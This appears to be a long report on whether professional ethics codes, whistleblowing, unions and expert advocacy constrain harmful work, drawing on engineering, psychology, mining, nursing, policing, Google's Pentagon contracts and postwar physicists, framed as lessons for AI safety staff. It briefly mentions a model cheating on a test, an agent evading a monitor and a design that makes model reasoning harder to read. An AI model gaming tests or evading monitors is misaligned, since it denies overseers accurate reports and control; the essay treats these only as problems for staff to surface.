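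Everyone then read eleven scenarios and, for each one, chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Some scenarios came from questions that developers had posted online. One resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's software cut a car's emissions only when it detected an inspection.

McNamara and colleagues found that seeing the code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, among students or professionals. In the Volkswagen scenario, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to write the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

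The experiment would probably have missed the effect of a code that changed one developer's mind in ten. With about 50 professionals in each group, a test like this reliably detects only gaps of roughly 27 percentage points or more, and the researchers' correction for running eleven tests raised that threshold. The comparison group had also just heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a specific code with a general appeal. Of the earlier studies in other occupations that McNamara and colleagues list, six found fewer unethical choices where there was a code and two found no effect.

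Later writers have relied heavily on this one result. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) and *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) both cite it as a reason to doubt that AI ethics guidelines change behaviour. Newer research examines rules written for the software itself. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao and Banyongrakkul (2026) studied 40,079 files in which developers give standing instructions to AI coding agents. The ethical rules they found mainly concerned developers and others involved in the project, whereas public ethics frameworks aim to protect users and society. Whether the agents obey these rules is still untested.

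A questionnaire experiment also leaves out most of what makes a code hard to follow, such as the risk of angering a manager or losing an income. At Volkswagen, software engineers raised objections with their managers but did not go to the authorities. They seem to have known that the software was wrong, so reading a code would not have taught them much. A code might still have helped if it had given them a reason to expect support from other engineers, but an experiment with isolated individuals cannot measure that effect.

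In a side-finding, none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards was willing to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Knowing how such a case ended may influence people more than a list of principles does, though students who follow the news may already be more careful.

### Three engineers at BART

Three engineers on the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), a new railway around San Francisco, went over their managers' heads. In *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*, Stephen Unger, who had helped write the IEEE's code of ethics, pieces together what happened from letters, memos and newspaper reports.

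BART's trains were to run at up to 80 miles an hour under automatic control. Westinghouse won the $26 million contract for the control system in 1967, and a consortium of engineering firms directed the construction. Holger Hjortsvang, a systems engineer at BART, thought neither BART nor the consortium was equipped to check Westinghouse's work. He wrote his superiors five memos, the first in April 1969, and predicted in one report that the system would fail and stop a train every three and a half hours. Max Blankenzee, a programmer who worked with him, got vague replies to his own memos and a warning not to become a "troublemaker". Robert Bruder, an electrical engineer in another section, objected to how BART and the consortium were supervising the installation and testing.

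Late in 1971 the three engineers took their concerns to Daniel Helix, one of BART's twelve directors. Helix circulated a report to the rest of the board and then told the press. At a public meeting in February 1972 a consulting engineer presented the criticisms, and the board backed its managers by ten votes to two (one source gives eight to two). The managers then worked out who had gone to Helix. On 3 March they told the three to resign and, when the engineers refused, dismissed them without written reasons.

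Bruder had phoned the president of the California Society of Professional Engineers just before the board met. The society's state officers and its local Diablo chapter investigated, though BART's top managers declined to meet them. The society's investigators concluded that the engineers had acted in the public interest, and in June they sent a report to the state senate. But the chapter's public petition for an inquiry did not mention the dismissals, and the society considered going to court for the three engineers but never did.

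On 2 October, three weeks after the first section opened to passengers, the automatic control failed and a train overran the station at Fremont, injuring several people. A report for the state legislature broadly confirmed the three engineers' concerns, as did a panel of distinguished engineers. The legislature's report did not mention the three, who were by then suing BART for $885,000. Blankenzee alleged that BART officials had discouraged other employers from hiring him.

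The IEEE came to their aid nearly three years after the dismissals. In March 1974 its committee on the social effects of technology, in which Unger was a leading figure, asked the directors to intervene. On 9 January 1975 the IEEE filed a friend-of-the-court brief. It took no position on the facts but asked the court to rule that an engineer's contract includes an unwritten term to protect public safety, so that an employer who fires an engineer for doing so breaks the contract.

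Shortly afterwards BART offered to settle, reportedly for $75,000, less than a tenth of what the engineers had claimed. The engineers accepted because they were short of money and unsure of winning. They had also falsely denied to their managers that they were behind Helix's intervention, which weakened their case. Because the case was settled, the court never ruled on the IEEE's argument.

Unger judged that the three BART engineers had behaved as the NSPE's code required, by notifying "the proper authority" of a danger, but he does not show that they did so because of the code. The case is better evidence that conduct can change a profession's institutions, since the IEEE concluded from it that a code was of little use to engineers who lost their jobs for following it.

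### The IEEE's ethics support

Unger's committee wanted the IEEE to provide ethics support, meaning help such as advice, money or legal briefs for engineers whose employers punish them for acting ethically. The directors at first wanted only a procedure for disciplining members who broke the code, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Key Milestones Missing From an Ethics Support Timeline on The Institute*, which volunteers campaigning for ethics support wrote in 2017. In 1978 the directors agreed to provide support as well, and gave both jobs to a new Member Conduct Committee.

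The IEEE committee's first case concerned Virginia Edgerton, who had lost her job after trying to stop a new police dispatch system from degrading New York City's 911 service. The IEEE backed her, but IEEE Spectrum's *A Passionate Proponent of Professional Ethics for Engineers* records that she did not get her job back and that the city did not acknowledge a problem. Over the next 18 years, the committee did almost no support work and disciplined one member. Unger blamed the lack of publicity, since few members knew that the committee could help them, or even that the IEEE had a code of ethics.

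In August 1996 the IEEE opened an ethics hotline. Volunteers answered one or two queries a week, mostly by email. They gave no legal advice, never told callers what to do and did not claim to speak for the IEEE. One engineer reported that a misplaced valve in his company's infant respirator could expose babies to dangerously high pressure. Another said that a team writing software to monitor intensive-care patients planned to cut back on testing because it was so late. In two cases the volunteers suggested that callers apply for formal support, and the IEEE granted it for the first time since Edgerton. IEEE Spectrum recounts that Salvador Castro, whose employer fired him after he tried to get a defect in an infant incubator corrected, also came to the IEEE through the hotline and won its backing. His case was still in court in 2021.

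It is hard to tell how much the hotline changed what engineers or employers did. Unger wrote that several callers reached satisfactory outcomes, but he admitted in *IEEE Engineering Ethics Cases* (Unger, 1999) that nobody had carefully investigated most of the cases and that he did not know how most of them ended. He thought societies could do more by contacting employers early and quietly, because a manager finds it harder to ignore an engineer when a large organisation takes an interest.

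The IEEE's executive committee closed the hotline in August 1997, after a year. It acted on a recommendation from the IEEE's insurance committee, without hearing from the ethics committee that ran the hotline. A task force that the executive committee had appointed advised reopening the hotline in February 1998, but the executive committee rejected the advice and refused to release the report. Unger had just won re-election as chair of the ethics committee, but he had to leave the room while the IEEE's lawyer gave his opinion.

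By Unger's account, the lawyers had two objections. The first was that someone might sue the IEEE over the hotline's advice. Unger asked other organisations and learned that an accountants' institute about the size of the IEEE answered over 7,000 ethics calls a year and had never been sued over them. The American Association of University Professors had advised professors about trouble at work for decades and had never been sued over its advice either. The task force got a quote of about $5,000 a year for $1 million of insurance, but the IEEE's treasurer said, without explaining why, that the available policies were unsatisfactory.

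The second legal objection was to a proposed fund to help engineers in trouble, financed by voluntary contributions from members. Tax authorities might treat its payments as private benefits, which a charity may not give to insiders, and the IEEE could then lose its tax exemption. A lawyer suggested asking the authorities for a ruling in advance. When the ethics committee agreed, it was warned that the request might lead the authorities to look into the IEEE's other activities. The professors' association had run a similar fund for over 40 years without losing its exemption.

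Unger took part in this dispute, and the IEEE's reasons are known mainly through him. The volunteers of 2017 could find no published justification from the board. His comparison with the accountants is weaker than it looks, because many people who called the accountants may only have wanted a rule explained. His comparison with the professors is closer, and it suggests that the legal risk was small. A more basic disagreement may explain why the executive committee accepted weak arguments. Wally Read, the IEEE's president in 1996, said in 1998 that the IEEE should stay out of ethical disputes between employers and employees.

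In 2005 the board made that view a rule by adding a line to the ethics committee's manual that barred the committee from "employee-employer disputes". Walter Elden, a retired engineer who had helped draft the 1977 support procedures, asked whether this covered only union bargaining, which the IEEE's constitution already forbids. *An Input to the Task Force To Restore IEEE Ethics Advice* (Elden, 2015) reports that a senior manager told him it included ethical disputes. Elden guessed that directors had wanted to protect employers. Some of the hotline's work moved to a help line at the separate Online Ethics Center.

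A bylaw had also barred the committee's members from giving individuals any advice, according to an older version quoted in a volunteers' draft on ETHW, an engineering history wiki. The version in IEEE (2022) bars only advice "regarding complaints", and lets members explain how to report misconduct. A separate bylaw still allows the IEEE to support engineers whose livelihoods are at risk because they followed the code. The IEEE could therefore do for another engineer what it did for the three at BART, but only if its board agrees after a preliminary investigation.

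Reporting misconduct to the IEEE became easier in April 2021, when members gained one central channel for anonymous reports (The Institute, 2021). But the conduct must be clearly connected to the IEEE's own policies, operations or interests, according to its *What to Know Before Submitting a Report*. If the safety staff in the test case asked the IEEE whether to approve the cheaper design, it would probably refer them to a complaints form instead of answering.

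### The psychologists and interrogation

The American Psychological Association (APA) had more influence over its members' careers than the IEEE did, because many state licensing boards apply its code of ethics. After the September 2001 attacks, psychologists advised interrogators at the Guantánamo Bay prison, and two psychologists designed the harsh methods the CIA used in its secret prisons. In June 2005 the APA convened a task force on whether such work was ethical. Six of its nine voting members had ties to the military or the intelligence agencies.

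The task force met for a weekend and concluded that psychologists could help with interrogations, partly to keep the interrogations safe. Its report barred psychologists from taking part in torture but relied largely on American law to define torture, at a time when government lawyers were reading that law very narrowly. The APA's board used emergency powers to adopt the report as policy within days, without a vote by the association's elected council.

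In 2006 the American Medical Association and the American Psychiatric Association told their members not to take part directly in interrogations, and the Pentagon said it would turn to psychologists instead. The psychiatrists had kept their members out of the work but had not ended it. An AI engineer's refusal could fail in the same way if a company gave the design work to people from another field.

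The dissenters inside the APA included Jean Maria Arrigo, a member of the task force, who criticised its make-up and secrecy. Some members stopped paying their dues. In 2007 the council condemned a list of interrogation techniques but voted down a proposal to keep psychologists out of the detention centres. The dissenters collected enough signatures to force a ballot of all members. In September 2008 the members voted by 8,792 to 6,157 that psychologists should not work where people were held in violation of international law or the US Constitution, unless they worked for the detainees or for an independent group protecting human rights.

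Psychologists nevertheless stayed at Guantánamo for seven more years. The APA had told members before the ballot that the resolution would not become part of the code of ethics, so the ethics committee could not punish anyone for ignoring it. In 2013 the association closed without charges a long-running complaint against a military psychologist who had advised on interrogations at Guantánamo.

An outside investigation changed this. In 2014 the New York Times reporter James Risen published evidence that APA officials had worked closely with the government on the 2005 policy, and the board hired David Hoffman, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate. In his July 2015 report, Hoffman concluded that APA officials had colluded with Pentagon officials to keep the ethical guidelines loose, mainly to please the Pentagon, one of the largest employers of psychologists. He found no evidence that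 they had known about the CIA's programme, but thought they had strong reasons to suspect abuse and had avoided finding out. Several senior APA officials left. Some of the people Hoffman criticised deny colluding, and in 2017 a group of them sued him and the APA for defamation.

In August 2015 the APA's council voted 157 to 1 to ban psychologists from taking part in national security interrogations. By the end of the year the general responsible for Guantánamo had withdrawn psychologists from much of their work with detainees there, citing the new rules. The APA has no authority over the military, but military psychologists need state licences, which probably gave the ban much of its force. In January 2016 the Pentagon asked the APA to reconsider. The council kept the ban, and in 2018 it rejected a proposal to let military psychologists treat detainees at sites like Guantánamo.

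The ban has therefore survived pressure from a major employer, but it has not faced the hardest test, which would be a government that wants to use methods like the CIA's. President Obama had ended those methods in 2009, and Congress restricted interrogators by law a few months after the APA's vote. By the time psychologists gave up this work, the government had much less use for it. The ban would also have done little to stop the two psychologists who designed the CIA's programme. One had never joined the APA, the other left in 2006, and the CIA paid their company $81 million.

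### Which reforms lasted

The psychologists' ban lasted longer than the engineers' hotline, although far more powerful people opposed it. The most important difference is that someone outside the employer's control could enforce the ban. A psychologist who broke the APA's rules risked losing a licence that the military could not replace, while an engineer who ignored the IEEE's code risked at most expulsion from a society that many engineers never join. An employer who punished an engineer for following the code risked only bad publicity from the IEEE.

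Members' votes helped in both professions, but they protected only what was on the ballot. IEEE members had voted for professional activities in 1972, which made ethics support possible, but the directors created the services themselves and could end them on their own authority. Elden therefore wanted to write ethics support into the IEEE's constitution, which only a vote of the members can change. The psychologists' 2008 ballot had little immediate effect because it carried no penalty. But it gave the dissenters a text with the authority of the whole membership, and the council's 2015 resolution was partly meant to implement it.

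Outside investigators could get evidence that members could not. Hoffman had the APA's internal emails, and his findings persuaded the council, which had resisted the dissenters for years, to side with them almost unanimously. In the BART case, outside inquiries showed that the three engineers were right about the trains. But the engineers gained little, because the legislature's report left out their dismissals and BART's managers refused to meet the California society that investigated the dismissals. At the IEEE, the only inquiry into the hotline was internal, and the officials it contradicted could suppress it.

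The IEEE closed the hotline even though it cost very little, so a shortage of money does not explain the closure. Money mattered more to the people who took the risks. The BART engineers gave up their chance of a legal precedent partly because they could not afford to wait for a trial. A fund like the one Unger proposed twenty years later might have let them continue, and a ruling in their favour could have protected engineers outside the IEEE as well.

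In *Review of Engineers for Change* (2013), Unger still thought of professional societies as potentially powerful allies. But he concluded that a trade union would be the most powerful defence for ethical engineers, and he knew of only one engineering union still operating, at Boeing.

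## Do organised employees make the public safer?

Unger wanted engineers to have a union because it could defend those who warned of danger. But union officers answer to the members who elect them, and what those members want from their employer may help the public, harm it or not affect it. Researchers have studied this among coal miners, nurses and sheriffs' deputies, and the results differ sharply.

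### Coal mines and hospitals

Safety was one of the reasons American coal miners organised. Three of the eleven demands in the United Mine Workers' first constitution, adopted in 1890, concerned miners' safety and health. By the 1980s the union had safety committees at individual mines, which made their own inspections and accompanied federal inspectors. Under the union's contract with an association of coal operators, a committee could shut down a dangerous section of a mine in extreme cases.

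Even so, most studies of the 1970s and 1980s did not find that union mines were safer, and several found that they reported more injuries. Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, suspected that the injury figures were misleading. Miners without a union may not report an injury for fear of their employer, while a union may encourage members to report everything, including some doubtful claims. Morantz therefore separated injuries by how easy they were to hide. An employer can dispute whether work caused a bad back, but can hardly dispute an amputation or hide a death.

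Using federal records for 2,635 underground mines from 1993 to 2010, Morantz compared union and non-union mines while allowing for differences such as size, age, productivity and location. The result for each kind of injury is a ratio:

ratio = injuries per hour worked in union mines ÷ injuries per hour worked in similar non-union mines

| Kind of injury | Ratio | Union mines had |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0.346 | 65% fewer |
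| Traumatic injuries (such as fractures, burns and amputations, and all deaths) | 0.765 | 24% fewer |
| All injuries | 1.148 | 15% more |
| Non-traumatic injuries | 1.351 | 35% more |

Unions probably prevented serious accidents and also got more minor injuries recorded. The estimated reduction in deaths is imprecise, plausibly anywhere from 29% to 83%, because the sample contains only 353 deaths. The estimated reduction in traumatic injuries is 14% to 32%.

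Morantz could not observe how experienced or well paid the miners at each mine were, and either could explain why union miners had fewer accidents. But most scholars think that dangerous mines are more likely to unionise, which would make unions look less useful than they are. Unions were linked to fewer traumatic injuries mainly in larger mines, perhaps because small ones struggle to keep an active safety committee, and the link became clear only from about 1999. This is fairly good evidence that unions made large mines safer in recent decades, but it concerns the safety of their own members, not the public.

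Hospitals are a better test of whether the public benefits. In *Nurse Unions and Patient Outcomes*, Dube, Kaplan and Thompson (2014) compared 39 Californian hospitals where nurses voted for a union with 11 where they voted against one. They looked at 13 patient outcomes that medical researchers had already linked to nursing quality, such as bedsores, blood clots and pneumonia caught in hospital. Fixing the list in advance stopped them from choosing measures that favoured unions.

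After the votes, the hospitals with new unions did better than the others on 12 of the 13 outcomes. The average improvement was about 6% of a standard deviation, which is small compared with the usual differences between hospitals. The only two changes that were statistically significant on their own were much larger. Cases of metabolic shock, a complication of diabetes and surgery, fell by 17%, and cases of delusion, disorientation and depression fell by more than half. Dube and colleagues found no effect on deaths in most of their tests.

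Hospitals where nurses tried to unionise had been getting worse, so some might have recovered anyway. However, the hospitals that rejected a union had been following a similar path before the vote, and the largest improvement came in the year the union won. The main weakness is that the comparison rests on only 11 hospitals. Using a larger national sample, Sojourner, Grabowski and colleagues (2012) compared nursing homes where a union narrowly won with those where it narrowly lost, and found no effect on the quality of care. Nursing home work is different, but their result is a reason not to expect every nurses' union to help patients.

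Strikes can seriously harm patients. Dube and colleagues cite research by Gruber and Kleiner, who found that the average nurses' strike raised deaths among hospital patients by over 18%. Strikes take up a tiny share of working days, so a union could still improve care over the whole year, but the strikes that give it bargaining power can harm the patients in hospital at the time.

### Deputies with bargaining rights

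In January 2003 the Florida Supreme Court gave sheriffs' deputies, who work for counties, the right to bargain collectively. City police officers already had it. *Collective Bargaining Rights and Police Misconduct* (Dharmapala, McAdams and Rappaport, 2018) uses the city officers as a comparison group. The two groups do similar work, and their records had followed similar trends, so if violence rose among deputies but not among city police, the ruling was the most likely cause.

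The researchers counted violent incidents from 1996 to 2015 in a state database of misconduct, where local agencies had already upheld most of the complaints. After the ruling, violent incidents at sheriffs' offices rose by about 40% relative to city police departments. The starting rate was low, at roughly one incident every two years in each office, so a typical office with 210 officers had one additional incident about every five years. The rise was larger in offices that signed union contracts. There was also a less certain rise in offices that never signed one, possibly because managers there conceded some of the same things once their deputies could unionise.

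Police contracts often make it harder to investigate and punish an officer. Florida law already gave officers unusual protection, including the right to see all the evidence before an interview, so a contract could add less there than in many states. The published version of *Collective Bargaining Rights and Police Misconduct* (2022) shows that violence also rose among officers hired before the ruling, so a change in the type of recruit probably did not cause the increase. Serving deputies seem to have become less afraid of punishment.

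Goncalves studied similar Florida records but compared agencies where officers voted for a union with agencies where they voted against one. He found only small, statistically insignificant effects. Dharmapala and colleagues argue that the two results are fairly consistent, because a right to bargain can change an agency that never unionises. They may be right, but the 40% figure is less secure because Goncalves found so little using a sensible alternative method. Neither study suggests that police unions make the public safer.

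### Who is in danger and whom the rules restrain

The miners' union wanted rules that protected its members and restrained the mine's owners, and it paid for inspectors who knew the mine. Nurses work in the conditions that contribute to their patients' diabetic shock, but do not face that danger themselves. If a ward has too few nurses or loses its experienced staff, patients get worse care and the remaining nurses have a harder job. Better conditions for nurses may therefore help patients as a side effect, though Dube and colleagues' main comparison cannot show whether this explains their result.

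In the deputies' case, the danger to the public came from the members themselves. A rule against excessive force restrains officers and can get them dismissed, so a union that does its duty to defend an accused officer may weaken the rule. Nobody in the contract negotiations represents the person the officer hit. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, describes Rushin's finding that police unions and employers typically negotiate these contracts out of public view.

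The same union can help the public with one rule and harm it with another. A nurses' union that wins safer staffing may also defend a careless nurse against dismissal. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a union of AI researchers would be good for safety in general.

Like miners, AI researchers have a personal stake in safety, since a catastrophe would kill them along with everybody else. Unlike miners, many also own shares that gain value if their company moves fast, so they may accept risks that the public would refuse. They would probably support rules that restrain managers, such as a minimum testing period or a right for outside evaluators to question staff. They would have less reason to support rules that restrain researchers, such as close monitoring of their own experiments or personal penalties for signing misleading safety reports.

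OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang shows how hard it would be to separate the two kinds of rule. A union could have demanded to see the evidence against them and challenged the searches of their phones. It would have owed the same defence to an engineer who really had leaked a dangerous design to a competitor. Most people who fear the companies' secrecy would want the protection despite this drawback.

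The mining figures also suggest a benefit that does not depend on members being willing to make sacrifices. Union miners reported more minor injuries, probably in part because they were less afraid to. The equivalents at an AI company include a model cheating on a test and an agent evading a monitor for a few minutes. If staff could report these without fear, managers and evaluators would learn of problems earlier, whatever the staff think about the pace of development.

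### Google's staff and the Pentagon

Technology workers have tried to protect strangers more directly than miners or nurses did, though usually without a union. Their best-known victory came in 2018, when Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage programme. Thousands of employees had signed a petition against the work in April, and dozens had resigned in May (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). Digital Trends put the number of signatures at more than 4,000.

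On 7 June Google also published a set of AI principles, which included its pledge on weapons and surveillance. The pledge ruled out any technology made mainly to injure people or to help others do so, but Google would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, recruitment, and search and rescue. Greene (2018), who headed Google's cloud business, wrote in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* that Google would give up certain government contracts as a result.

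Employees found the next campaigns harder. In 2020, staff asked Google to stop selling its technology to police departments (Fortune, 2020). The company refused, saying its ordinary products would remain available to governments. It added that employees had made over 500 suggestions for products that might help fight racism.

Google removed the pledge in February 2025. In Google's *Responsible AI*, two senior executives wrote that the technology had changed since 2018, that countries were competing for leadership in AI, and that democracies ought to lead. They presented three new principles without mentioning weapons, but the Jersey Evening Post (2025) and other newspapers compared the old and new versions and reported what had been removed. The staff had won a promise that the company could withdraw without their agreement, and it lasted less than seven years.

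By April 2026 Google was negotiating to let the Pentagon use its models for classified work. On Monday 27 April more than 600 employees, many of them at Google DeepMind, sent a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse. They argued that harmful uses might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them" (News India Times, *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*). The signers included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to The Next Web. A person familiar with the deal told Bloomberg that Google signed it at 4 p.m. the same day (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026).

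The reported terms support the employees' argument. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) describes a contract that allows Google's AI to be used for "any lawful government purpose". Both sides agreed that the models should not carry out domestic mass surveillance, or run autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But the contract gives Google no right to veto the government's lawful decisions, and Google must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. The company called the deal a responsible way to support national security.

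The 2026 letter had about a seventh as many signatures as the Maven petition, and it arrived when the negotiations were almost over. Even a larger and earlier protest would have faced a government ready to punish refusal. In February the Pentagon had cut off Anthropic after it insisted on limits for surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted classified work, so Google's managers could also argue that refusing would change little. By 1 May eight companies had agreements for classified work, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

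Some of the opponents left, and others joined the DeepMind union drive. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported that a director left in June because of the contracts. Sofia Liguori resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her as saying that such technology "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war".

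### Counting protests from newspapers

Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, tried to measure this activism more systematically. Abdalla and a colleague searched American newspapers up to March 2025 for reports of protest by Google and Microsoft staff. From 11,859 articles they identified 153 actions, ranging from one person's resignation to a mass petition.

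| What employees did | Actions | Why they did it | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked to the press anonymously | 33 (22%) | Pay, benefits and employment status | 43 (28%) |
| Petitioned or argued internally | 33 (22%) | Diversity and discrimination | 24 (16%) |
| Sued the company | 25 (16%) | Palestine and opposition to war | 22 (14%) |
| Everything else | 62 (41%) | Sexual harassment | 15 (10%) |
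| | | Everything else | 49 (32%) |

Employees acted most often over their own working conditions, as in most workplaces. But they also took 22 actions over Palestine and war, a substantial number given that they would not be in danger themselves, which suggests that well-paid engineers don't care only about their pay.

The number of reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then fell. Abdalla writes that successes have also become rarer since Google staff stopped Project Maven and Project Dragonfly, a plan for a censored search engine in China. He gives two reasons. Companies now retaliate more readily against protesters, and they sign contracts with clauses that prevent them from cancelling under pressure from staff. Under these contracts, even a manager who agrees with employees may no longer be able to give them what they want.

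The claim about success is plausible and fits Google's history, but the table records what employees did and why, not how often they won. A few famous victories from 2018 are weak evidence of a trend, especially since people tend to remember the protests that worked.

Newspapers are also an uneven record. Abdalla acknowledges that the fall after 2020 could reflect editors' choices as well as employees' behaviour. Reporters are more likely to cover a sit-in than a meeting at which a manager drops a project, so newspapers will miss many of the quieter successes. Two companies that reporters follow closely may also not resemble the rest of the industry.

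Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024) met the same difficulty in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, which covers only collective protests but includes other companies. They found 25 protests about AI between 2010 and 2020, ten of them against particular corporate contracts. They searched only in English, and 58% of the protests in their wider archive took place at seven American companies. They invited outsiders to add missing cases, but these additions made up only about 5% of the total.

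Danger from the models themselves is not among the main motives in Abdalla's count of technology protests, which ends before the wave of concern that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation in 2026. Anyone who uses the count to predict the outcome of a campaign over AI safety therefore has to argue by analogy.

### From military contracts to model design

The analogy understates employees' bargaining power. In 2018 Google's engineers were working on Project Maven for the Pentagon, and the company needed them to continue. The 2026 deal gives the Pentagon access to commercial models that already existed, so the staff who objected had little work to withhold. A new architecture is more like Maven, because a company cannot adopt it unless engineers design, test and train it.

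Also, no customer as powerful as the Pentagon is demanding a model whose reasoning is harder to read, or will blacklist the company for not building one. Managers may still want the savings. But several executives have said publicly that they share the worry about dangerous models, whereas Google's leaders openly defended military work. Organised employees can sometimes get managers to act on a concern they already partly share.

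On the other hand, a contract is signed on a particular date, and reporters heard about the Pentagon negotiations before Google signed. A change of architecture may start as one experiment among hundreds, and the company may have trained the model before most employees hear of it. The harm from such a change is also harder to picture. Employees could name the kinds of people who might die in a drone strike, but a loss of monitorability hurts nobody until a later failure that monitoring might have exposed.

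Nedzhvetskaya and Tan list three grounds on which workers claim a say over AI: they are subject to the technology, they made it, and they know it closely. Close knowledge was the weakest ground for the signers of the Google letter, who complained that they would never learn what the military did. It is the strongest ground for safety staff who object to a design, since they may understand better than managers how the design affects monitoring. This knowledge should help them persuade colleagues, but it helps less with the public, who cannot check what they say.

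Google's employees also relied mostly on petitions and resignations, and a petition commits nobody to further action. The mining union's committees, by contrast, had access to the workplace, a right to accompany inspectors, and a contract that let them stop dangerous work. For the test case, the closest equivalent would be a clause that lets an elected staff committee suspend work on the cheaper design until an outside evaluator has examined it.

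Such a clause could survive managers changing their minds better than Google's pledge did, because they would need the union's agreement to remove it before the contract expired. It might also meet their objection about the rival, because the miners negotiated with an association of operators and so had the same power at competing companies. But they had that power only at union mines, which fell from about 18% of the underground mines in Morantz's data in 1993 to 9% by 2010.

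## Does taking sides cost a profession its authority?

The public cannot check what safety staff say about a design, so it has to decide whether to believe them. Many professionals think campaigning makes experts less credible, and want a profession to publish its findings and leave politics to politicians, even when its members are alarmed.

### The case for neutrality

Suppose a listener thinks there is a probability p that a new design is dangerous. An honest expert warns only if the danger is real, while a campaigner warns whatever the evidence shows. If the listener thinks there is a probability c that the expert is a campaigner, a warning should raise the listener's estimate of the danger to:

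p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × c)

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real, and is sure the profession would warn about it if it were. If the listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the profession would give the same warning without a real danger, the warning raises the listener's estimate to about 71%. If that chance is 60%, the warning raises the estimate only to about 29%. A profession that is always campaigning may therefore find that few people react when it has something urgent to report.

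Philosophers call the norm against taking sides value neutrality. Under this norm, as Hicks (2023) explains in *The Nature endorsement and the value-free ideal*, experts should avoid value judgments where values are controversial, or look for a balanced position.

Neutrality also keeps a profession together. People join a physics society because they are physicists, and they vote for different parties. A society that backs one party uses the dues and reputations of members who support the other. If those members resign, the society becomes more one-sided, and the next partisan statement becomes easier to pass.

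A profession that takes sides can also lose the half of the public that disagrees with it. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, cite a survey in which 67% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans wanted scientists to take an active part in policy debates. Stewart-Williams writes in *Should Scientific Organizations Endorse* that people lose faith in politicised institutions even when they share the institutions' politics.

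Americans may be unusually divided over whether scientists should take sides. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, and only 23% disagreed that scientists should advocate specific policies, though conservatives were less supportive of scientists' involvement in policy.

### What silence does

Critics of neutrality reply that somebody makes the decision even when the experts say nothing. The existing arrangement then continues, and the experts' silence helps whoever benefits from it. When the IEEE decided to stay out of disputes between engineers and their employers, the engineers had to face the employers alone.

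Unger gives another example from the IEEE. In 2000 its society on the social effects of technology wrote to the US attorney general about Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos engineer held in solitary confinement on charges of mishandling nuclear secrets. The IEEE's president would not endorse the letter. Lee eventually pleaded guilty to one of 59 charges, and the judge apologised to him for his treatment.

Unger's figures also give some reason to doubt that politics drives members away. His group at the IEEE had over 4,000 members in 1987, when he considered it militant, and about 2,000 in 2013, when it had become an ordinary scholarly society. Many other things changed in those years, so this is only weak evidence.

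A profession that never warns the public also gives it no information, because the profession is silent whether a product is safe or not. People may even take the silence as reassurance. But speaking out has drawbacks too, so it is worthwhile only if it achieves something. American physicists have tried it on a large scale.

### Physicists and the bomb

Leo Szilard had asked physicists in 1939 to keep quiet about fission, but in 1945 many of those who had built the bomb went to Washington to talk about it. Younger scientists formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists to lobby for civilian control of atomic energy and for nuclear disarmament. It soon became the Federation of American Scientists, with about 3,000 members.

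The first bill before Congress would have allowed serving military officers to run the new atomic agency. The scientists fought it in the newspapers and at hearings, and a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon became the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946. The Act moved the bomb programme from the War Department to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. This was a victory for the scientists, but they did not get the openness many of them wanted. Aidinoff and Kaiser explain that the law made whole categories of nuclear information secret from the moment of discovery.

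The FBI and the House Committee on Un-American Activities then accused the federation and several of its members of Communist sympathies, using selective leaks and public hearings. In 1948 the House committee called Edward Condon, a physicist who had advised McMahon, "one of the weakest links in our atomic security", but it never showed that he was disloyal. Over the following years anti-communist investigations hit young nuclear physicists harder than members of any other academic discipline. Their lawyers often could not see the evidence because it was classified.

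These attacks do not show that physics lost its authority. The government kept funding the research, and civilian control outlasted the attacks. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory, chaired the commission's main advisory committee until 1952, though he lost his security clearance two years later. The attacks mostly harmed individuals, especially junior ones, and many of them might have come under suspicion during the Cold War even if they had never lobbied anyone.

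### A day without research at MIT

By the late 1960s MIT did more research for the Pentagon than any other university. About fifty senior professors, including the heads of physics, chemistry and biology, signed a statement against the misuse of science. They wanted to turn research away from weapons and towards environmental and social problems, and opposed a planned missile defence system. On 4 March 1969 staff and students stopped research for a day to hold talks and debates. Around thirty other universities held similar events.

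Participants lost little more than a day's work, and the immediate effect was small. That August the Senate came within one vote of stopping the missile defence system, but the physicists who testified against it probably influenced senators more than the stoppage did.

The stoppage did more to create organisations. The professors' group became the Union of Concerned Scientists, which later criticised the nuclear industry's self-regulation. The more radical Science for the People grew out of the same protests.

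Angrier demonstrations followed that autumn outside MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed guidance systems for missiles. The protests led MIT to decide in 1970 to give up the laboratory, which became independent in 1973. Under its new name, Draper, it continued to design missile guidance for the Pentagon.

### Refusing "Star Wars" money

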